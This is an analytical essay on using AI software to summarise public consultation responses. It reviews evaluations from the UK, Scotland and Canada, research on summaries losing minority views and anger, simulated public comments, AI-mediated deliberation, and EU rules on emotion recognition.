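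The label "Other" was meant for responses whose point was missing from the list of themes. Consult used it 47 times and the officials 793 times. The officials said they used it partly because they needed somewhere to put responses with a negative sentiment. The team had deliberately kept the themes neutral in tone, which would explain why these responses were hard to place. The officials also used the label for points the list had missed, and sometimes by mistake. The evaluation doesn't break down the 793 by reason.

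In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they were also removing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the software had often missed a reason that a person could see. When the officials went back to these responses, they often found them covered by a longer list of themes that the software had produced before merging. Many of these points were therefore lost when the software condensed the list.

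Makinson and colleagues consider the corrections minor because they moved the average theme by only about one place or less in the ranking. That is reassuring if officials want to know which concerns are most common, but less useful for a complaint like the broken promise, which can be true even if it ranks last.

Britain's Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test in which human analysts and the software worked separately on the same responses. The software found 124 (75%) of the 165 main themes that the analysts had found. When it assigned themes to individual responses, its F1 score was 0.75.

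In live use, people started from the software's work and changed what they disagreed with. Measured against their corrected version, the software found 90% of the themes, and its F1 score for assigning them was 0.93. Some of the improvement probably came from better models and different questions. But people who see the software's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, which would raise the scores, and the department acknowledges this risk. The same caution applies to the Scottish result.

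The tool also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter a great deal to policy. This feature is the most likely to save the three comments about the promise. The department tested it only in live use, with reviewers starting from the software's list and reading a random sample of responses. If five people out of 15,000 make a point, a random sample of 200 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. So reviewers can confirm a rare point that the software found, but they will seldom notice one that it missed.

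The department's performance measures cover whether the tool finds the right themes, assigns them correctly and ranks them in the right order. They don't cover tone or strength of feeling, although reviewers noticed a few cases where the tool had misread sentiment. The department also found no consistent difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. But that test used people recruited through a research website, who probably had less reason to be angry than people who answer a real consultation. The Independent Commission that reviewed the water sector in England and Wales also checked its AI-assisted tool on themes and sentiment. These evaluations are good evidence that software can identify what a response is about, and fairly good evidence that it can identify which side the writer is on. None tested whether officials could distinguish a furious response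 from a mild one after the software had processed it.

### Six sentences about trust

Canada's recent consultation on AI makes it possible to compare a published summary with what people wrote. In October 2025 the government gave the public 30 days to answer 26 questions about its national AI strategy. It received more than 64,600 responses from about 11,300 participants, sorted them with several language models and had staff check the results at several stages. Mahajan compared the official six-sentence summaries for two topics, education and public trust, with the English answers of 2,496 and 2,757 people, respectively.

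Like the researchers who recounted the French answers, Mahajan compared texts by turning them into lists of numbers. The similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and typically much lower if the texts have little in common. For each respondent, Mahajan calculated

coverage(i) = the largest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), cos(eᵢ, s₂), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)

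where eᵢ is the respondent's list and s₁ to s₆ are the lists for the six summary sentences. A respondent needs only one similar sentence to be well covered.

Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. For comparison, Mahajan drew six respondents at random, treated their answers as the summary and measured everyone's coverage again. Over 2,000 such draws, coverage averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries did 9.1% and 8.0% worse than six random comments. Mahajan puts the probability of doing this badly by chance below 0.1%. But the draws had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022, so the official summaries were only about two standard deviations below average. If the draws followed a bell curve, about 2% would do as badly.

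The random comments also had some advantages. Mahajan joined each person's answers to as many as three questions, so up to eighteen answers from six people were compared with six sentences. Ordinary people's comments may also be closer in style to each other than to an official summary. The comparison is decent evidence that the summaries were narrow, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

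Mahajan counted respondents as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average, which gave exclusion rates of 16.9% for education and 15.3% for trust. The definition nearly guarantees rates like these, because about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line. A much better summary could have produced the same percentages.

Who was excluded does depend on the summary. Mahajan used software to sort the respondents into clusters with similar answers and a language model to name each cluster. The table shows the three clusters with the highest exclusion rates for each topic and two with very low rates.

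| Topic | Cluster | Respondents | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
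| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

For each topic, the three worst-covered clusters contain about 95% of everyone excluded. Most of them are critical of AI. The ranking of the clusters stayed the same when Mahajan changed the cutoff for exclusion. The same clusters were at a disadvantage with two other text-comparison programs, though results for individuals varied somewhat between programs.

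Mahajan calls the pattern unambiguous, which goes too far. The cluster named for scepticism towards AI in education was almost fully covered. Half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation were excluded, although that is not a radical demand and one sentence of the summary was about transparency. Something besides dissent must also affect who is excluded, and part of it is how people write. Short answers scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were excluded from both summaries, when about 54 would be expected by chance. Those people may have objected to AI each time, or they may have written two very short answers.

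The summaries covered assertive answers slightly better than others, by about 0.02, although Mahajan's discussion contradicts this estimate by describing direct language as a disadvantage. The estimate doesn't show that the summaries preserved anger, because the software counted an answer as assertive if it contained many words such as "must", "essential" and "requires", which officials use all the time. An answer saying that the minister should be ashamed of himself contains none of these words.

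The trust summary also mentioned strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation. A distrustful respondent might reasonably feel represented by this, even if the software found little similarity to her own words. Mahajan acknowledges the problem with the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into concerns about job displacement. The measure would give the comment a fairly low score, although the summary didn't leave it out. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

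The example also shows how a summary can keep a subject but weaken what people said about it. Mahajan had a language model compare 20 ideas from each summary with what people had written. It judged that the education summary had softened five ideas and the trust summary four, mostly ideas about urgency, opposition and risk. One sentence in the education summary reported that people emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the people who wrote the most similar comments wanted the humanities to replace training in AI. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether strength of feeling survives, but it covers only 40 ideas, judged by one rather small model.

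The study can't support Mahajan's conclusion that the losses are a structural effect of AI summarising. Any six-sentence summary would leave out most of what 2,500 people wrote, and nobody wrote one by hand for comparison. Officials used the software's output to draft the report, so they may have chosen what to include and how to phrase it.

At least one omission can't be blamed on the software. The official report gave no figures for how many people held each view, although a program that sorts responses into themes can easily count them. The BetaKit article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* searched the responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of them and about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, since a person who writes that privacy doesn't worry her still counts as mentioning a harm. But they show that the two subjects came up about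 equally often, which readers couldn't learn from the official report. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how it had weighted the responses, a spokesperson didn't answer that question.

### Was it the software or the editors?

The same Canadian report also summarised 32 papers from a panel of experts, again with the help of AI. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the Canadian law professor Geist compared that summary with the originals, using ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service, to summarise the papers' main themes and disagreements. The experts had argued that Canada is good at research but bad at putting it to use, and some partly blamed slow government. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would hold back Canadian firms. The government's summary presented trust in AI as a settled goal and seemed to give every priority equal weight.

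This suggests that AI summaries can preserve disagreement when someone asks for it. The government may have asked for something else, or its staff may have toned down the disagreement afterwards. The comparison is limited because Geist was sceptical of the panel from the start and gives examples instead of a systematic count. Expert papers are also easier to summarise than a thousand short comments because they set out disagreements at length.

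*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the software's effect, because language models wrote the summaries and no official edited them. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise the answers. To score the summaries, they recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers then trained a small program to predict such ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

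A test of minority views used two of the questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes people's lives, with 1,000 new respondents for each. Every model was worse at representing respondents who thought their own opinion differed from most Americans'. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07.

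The researchers also used software to find the roughly 10% of opinions that were most unusual compared with others on the same side or subject. The models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. So the models underrepresent minority views even without officials' involvement, though by a modest amount.

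The two methods found almost entirely different people. Many who thought they were in the minority expressed ordinary opinions with doubt, such as being unsure whether tariffs would help. The software picked out people with odd reasons, including one who thought tariffs were good for conversations about race and another who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither group is the same as people who object strongly, so the study doesn't show what happens to angry opinions. The scoring program's results also had only a moderate correlation with people's own ratings, about 0.48, though this was much higher than for general-purpose models.

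The summaries improved as the models read more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving. So an agency that gives a model 10,000 comments at once shouldn't assume that those beyond the first hundred or so made much difference to the summary. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of long inputs.

### Asking a model what people would say

An official could also skip the public and ask a language model how people would react to a proposal, which is cheap and can be done before a consultation opens. In earlier research described in *DOCKET*, telling a model to answer a survey as a member of a particular group could move its answers towards that group's real ones.

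DOCKET sets a harder test, of how well language models write comments rather than how well they summarise them. It gave the models 558 proposed US regulations, asked how each should change, and compared their comments with those people had sent. The table compares people's claims with those of GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

| Kind of claim | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
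| Asks for a change to it | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Makes a moral argument | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draws on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Makes a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |

An agency that relied on these simulated comments would expect people to dispute the proposal's details and would underestimate how many reject it altogether. It might not notice the problem from reading the simulated comments, because they resembled real ones in style. Between 65% and 80% of their stylistic features, such as citing market trends, also appeared in real comments, but only 18% to 33% of their claims did.

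The researchers had asked how each rule should change, which invites amendments more than outright rejection. The people who comment on a regulation also aren't a cross-section of the public. Many write because the rule bothers them a great deal, so opposition is likely to be high. A model produces a comment on any rule it receives. The models also spread their comments more evenly, covering 78% to 99% of the provisions in a typical proposal, while people commented on 46% and concentrated on a small fraction of those. People's silence about most of a regulation helps officials see which parts matter to them, and the simulated comments lack this information.

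When a model and a person commented on the same issue, the researchers checked whether they took the same side. GPT-5 mini agreed with commenters from government bodies 65% of the time and with labour unions 48% of the time. The larger GPT-5 was more balanced, agreeing with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Human commenters agreed with each other about 75% of the time. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

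Models told to write as a union or an advocacy group covered more of what people had written, mainly because most of them produced several times as many claims. But the share of their claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. GPT-5 improved more, from 18.1% to 24.7%, when it could draw on facts that real commenters had cited about other regulations. DOCKET infers that the models lacked information more than instructions.

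The newest model in the test is GPT-5, from 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Newer models may do considerably better, especially if they can look up what unions and residents have said before. But in the test, without such help, GPT-5 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5 mini, with 18.1% of its claims matching a real one compared with 19.6% for GPT-5 mini.

DOCKET suggests that a summarising tool would probably show the same preference for procedural arguments, but doesn't test this. A summariser works from the actual comments, so it is more likely to report moral objections and personal experience than a model that has to invent them. A simulation has only the proposal and whatever its developers or users have given it. If none of that material mentions that the council signed the bus contract before inviting comments, a simulated rider can't object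 to it, even if the council prompts it to be angry.

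## What should AI-assisted government preserve?

A council that buys software to read the letters it receives has to decide what the software should do with the angry ones. The software could ignore the anger and draft a position that most people can accept, or it could rewrite the letters as arguments that officials know how to handle. Or the council could leave the letters as they are, require a named official to answer them, and protect people's freedom to protest outside its own channels.

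### Looking for common ground

The best-known tool for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that legitimate decisions come from people exchanging reasons as equals.

In the experiments, people in groups of up to five each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A vote-counting rule called the Schulze method picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The software did this four times, and the members then ranked the four winners. They criticised the top-ranked statement, and the software used their criticisms to write new statements.

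Participants preferred the software's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen in discussions without a mediator. The software presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did, but the two didn't differ significantly in how well they presented the minority's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. But Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that people's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

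The software works from rankings and ignores how strongly anyone feels. Tessler and colleagues give the usual reasons, that the strength of people's preferences is hard to compare and easy to exaggerate. But a rider who finds a draft slightly disappointing has the same influence as one who would be stranded by the policy it endorses.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They propose giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. If 30% of participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given one, the software cannot choose it. Among 10,000 residents, 1,000 opponents of a new bus route could block any statement if they all prefer more than 90% of the drafts to it. If one draft in twenty claims that residents welcome the route,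 the opponents can keep it out. If three drafts in ten claim this, most of those drafts survive because the opponents prefer too few of the other drafts to them. The veto therefore protects a minority only if the model that writes the drafts does not misrepresent the group's views in too many of them.

Another problem is that with large groups, Tessler and colleagues warn, the method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in groups of ten. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But if 100 of the 1,000 would be stranded, whether the council hears about them could depend on where they sit. If one sits at each table, nine neighbours outnumber her, and if every table leaves out her complaint, the later stages have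 nothing about stranded riders to work with. If the 100 sit together at ten tables and those tables are combined, their complaint could make up the group's entire statement.

People can also become calmer without settling anything. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people in the United States each played an online seller quarrelling over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after an AI mediator stepped in, but didn't fall significantly after an inexperienced human did. Yet 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, and those differences could easily be due to chance. There was some evidence that AI mediators led to better deals when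 the two sides cared about different things, but an official who judged such a system by the tone of the messages would still overrate it.

Defenders of common ground don't want to hide disagreement. Tessler and colleagues say a good result could be a statement of what a group agrees on and what it doesn't. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform that groups people by how they vote on each other's comments and so maps where they disagree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want software to flag offensive language and suggest other phrasings without suppressing disagreement. They cite an experiment in which such suggestions improved conversations between political opponents without changing their views on policy.

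That seems a good way to help neighbours talk about buses, but it is a worse way to handle an accusation against the council, because the council would decide which criticisms of itself are too rude to pass on.

### Turning anger into arguments

Sharoff, a linguist at the University of Leeds, suggests that language models could turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments. Official forums favour formal reasoning, so people who can't write that way may go unheard. An EU-funded project called iDem already does the reverse, using software to simplify official documents for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. It found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it examined from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. The software rewrote a sentence that put life expectancy for Scottish males at 76.8 years to say that baby boys were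 expected to live 77 years. That loss of detail is harmless, but turning an angry letter into a structured argument can lose more.

Suppose a rider writes, "You stood in our church hall and promised us ten years. It's been three. My mother needs that bus for dialysis, and not one of you has had the guts to tell her." A translation might read, "The respondent is concerned about access to medical appointments and refers to earlier commitments on the length of service." An official could act on the concern about appointments. But the translation drops the accusation of a broken promise, the demand that a councillor face the rider's mother, and the mention of the church hall, which would have helped the official check the story.

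A better translation could keep the facts by reporting that councillors promised at a public meeting to provide ten years of service and ended it after three. But it would only inform a councillor of this, while the rider's letter called on him to be ashamed of himself.

Who does the translating also matters. If the rider uses the software herself and reads the result before sending it, she can put the promise back. The translation may help her, since officials find an insult easier to ignore than a precise allegation. If the council translates her letter after it arrives, she never learns what the software left out. Sharoff warns that summarising software learns mostly from formal writing such as news and government reports, so it may misread or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups.

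### Leaving anger as it is

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young staged a debate between a deliberative democrat, who thinks people in conflict should talk until they reach a reasonable agreement, and an activist, who doubts such talk is fair while one side has most of the power. According to Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, Young concluded that democratic theory needs both, although the two are in tension. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, finds this tension in circumstances where force counts for more than argument. People should rely on persuasion when conditions are favourable, but it is less clear what they should do when the other side doesn't. Other philosophers, including Talisse (2005) in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, side with the deliberative democrat.

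The signed bus contract supports the activist's argument, because riders who politely discuss how to improve the new route have already conceded the point they were angry about. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related complaint by critics of AI mediation, that treating political conflict as a technical problem depoliticises it.

But a council that leaves anger alone will learn most from people who are free to protest, and the woman on dialysis may not be. Officials who read furious letters unaided may also believe the false parts. Making a named official answer reduces that risk, because she has to find out which parts are true before she signs, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. Some people from transport organisations interviewed for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) suspected that the unspoken aim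 of official replies was to shut the conversation down.

The three policies suit different parts of the same letter. Software can look for common ground between the rider's wish for a bus and what her neighbours want. Translation may help her describe her mother's journey, if she controls the translation. The council needs to answer her accusation, and a statement that most of her neighbours endorse can't replace that answer.

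### What an average of +0.4 hides

Suppose 10,000 people rate the new route on a scale from −5 to +5. Nine thousand mild supporters answer +1 and 1,000 strong opponents answer −5. The average is

(9,000 × 1 − 1,000 × 5) / 10,000 = +0.4

which looks like approval. In another town, 7,000 people answer +1 and 3,000 answer −1. The average there is also +0.4, although nobody minds very much. Adding the percentage in favour makes the comparison more misleading, because the first town then looks happier, with 90% in favour against 70%. The standard deviation does distinguish the towns (1.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second), but few councillors would know what to make of it.

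A fuller report on the first town might read like this, with invented details:

> Nine thousand respondents mildly support the new route. One thousand oppose it as strongly as the scale allows. The average is +0.4, but it would be zero if the opponents' true position averaged −9. Most opponents live near the old route, and 120 say they could no longer reach a clinic. We phoned 50 of them and confirmed the problem for 44. Three people say the council promised ten years of service, and the minutes confirm this. Sixty people objected to the council signing the contract first, which we hadn't asked about. Respondents may not be typical of the town.

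The council could read all this and still choose the new route, but the report might also lead it to a better plan. If a small bookable minibus cut each opponent's loss from 5 to 1, and cost each supporter 0.2 in extra tax, the total would rise from 4,000 to 9,000 × 0.8 − 1,000 × 1 = 6,200. Even a planner who cares only about the total would want to know this, but she would have no reason to look for a better plan if she saw only the average of +0.4.

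### What to keep, and what it costs

Governments should keep people's original words alongside the summary. Each line of the summary should link to the comments behind it, and each comment to the lines it supports, so that people can find out what happened to theirs, which the French letter writers couldn't do. Storing the links is cheap, but protecting privacy and checking the software are expensive. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes an Australian consultation in which staff removed personal details, let respondents opt out and read every submission themselves. AI helped them identify themes more efficiently, but they ran into software problems and unpredictable costs. Reading 10,000 letters at two minutes each takes about 330 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. A small council might have to read only a random sample, plus everything that the software couldn't classify.

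Publishing the distribution of how strongly people feel requires one more question on the form and a chart. Some people will exaggerate, so a cluster of −5 ratings should prompt an investigation before it affects the decision.

Rare views need a separate list. Some organisations that the Department for Transport consulted feared that software might disregard an important point because only one person had made it. Staff could list every factual claim, however few people made it, and check those that would matter most if true. If 10,000 letters contain 200 such claims and each takes half an hour to check, staff will need another 100 hours, and many of the checks will find nothing useful.

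A council that wants to hear about issues its questions don't cover needs a free-text box, a way to record that someone rejects a question, and staff who will go outside and talk to protesters. Some of the same organisations thought that consultations already rely too much on open questions, which attract long and ambiguous answers. That objection is weaker now that software can sort free text.

The power to halt or reverse a decision is most valuable before the council does something it can't easily undo. Boston was able to withdraw its new school hours because it hadn't yet put them into effect. People who would benefit from a decision lose out during a pause. Suppose the 10,000 scores represent gains and losses spread over ten years. A three-month delay then loses a fortieth of the 4,000 net gain, or 100. But if opponents actually lose an average of 12 each, the route does a net harm of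 3,000, and a pause that reveals this in time prevents all of it. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of such a discovery is above about 3%.

A three-month pause in building a flood barrier might lead to deaths. Consultation can take a long time even when it works. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after people objected that the existing system might be unfair to older patients and overlook medical urgency. Doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years. Groups that oppose everything would also ask for a pause every time. A council could allow one pause of fixed length per decision and grant it for a claim that staff can check, regardless of the number of signatures.

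Finally, government should keep replying to the public. Personal replies to 10,000 people at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Publishing an answer to each distinct claim, signed by the official responsible, would take far less time. Together, the answers should say which claims the council found true, what it changed as a result and why it rejected the rest. In workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, few people expected a personal reply to a consultation response. They were more worried about AI answering letters, because they thought it would send generic replies to emotional messages. They wanted a human to check its drafts and take responsibility.

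Better software won't necessarily make replies faster. Some of the organisations thought the delays came from ministers who didn't like what a consultation had found. A published deadline would at least make such delays visible.

### Should software measure anger?

For its *Lab Long Read* (2019), Policy Lab, a British government team that tries out new ways of making policy, designed a prototype that sorted consultation responses into eight emotions, including anger, fear and trust, and tested it on made-up data. Policy Lab argued that officials especially need to know where the public's reaction turns to anger, because anger may call for a different response from other negative feelings. Managers could also use the results to support staff who have to read distressing material. Recording emotion gives the prototype an advantage over tools that record only a response's topic and the side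 it takes.

The labels may not be accurate, though. Hale and Gratch used a language model to rate emotions in the disputes they studied, then had people rate 50 of the messages. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Newer models may do better, but a council relying on labels like these would be much more likely to miss residents' fear than their anger.

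A more accurate system would be more dangerous in other ways. A file of anger scores with names attached is a list of the government's fiercest critics, and a later government may misuse it. People who know about the file may write more mildly or not at all, and the council could mistake their caution for satisfaction. If staff read the angriest letters first, campaigners can also ask a chatbot to make theirs angrier, and the scores will soon reflect who has heard about the rule more than who is angry.

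A council can get most of the benefit that Policy Lab described without keeping scores on individuals. The software could report how much anger there is on each topic, then delete each letter's score. Staff would read a random selection of calm and angry letters on every topic. The council could not track how particular people's feelings change, but it has no good reason to.

European law does little to restrict this kind of reading. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban both emotion inferred from written text and call centres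 that track customers' emotions by voice. So the ban would not stop a council from analysing residents' letters, and probably would not stop it from analysing the voices of those who phone to complain.

Voice analysis could still count as high-risk under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*, and high-risk systems carry duties such as risk assessments. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. The transparency duties of organisations that use emotion recognition still seem to start in August 2026, because VdA, a Portuguese law firm, lists them separately from the postponed duties.

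The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover a program that scores the anger in letters, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. Data protection law still applies to the letters, but councils will have to provide most of the safeguards against ranking people by their anger.

### Deciding against the angry

A government may rightly decide against angry people once it has understood and checked their claims. Their anger may rest on a mistake or serve an unjust demand, or giving in may hurt people who haven't protested, as it did with England's exam grades.

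In the bus case, the council could close the old route over the objections of 1,000 people at −5, because 9,000 others gain more in total. Its case would be stronger if it also ran the minibus, admitted that it broke its promise and explained why, and weaker if the same riders had also lost the last three decisions. If it can't explain why it signed the contract before inviting comments, it should reopen the decision even if the new route is better, because the riders' complaint about the timing is true and has nothing to do with journey times.

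Sometimes officials have to act before they hear from anyone. If a bridge on the old route is about to fail, the council should close it the same day and invite objections afterwards. It should also name the official who will answer them and the date by which she will decide whether the bus comes back.
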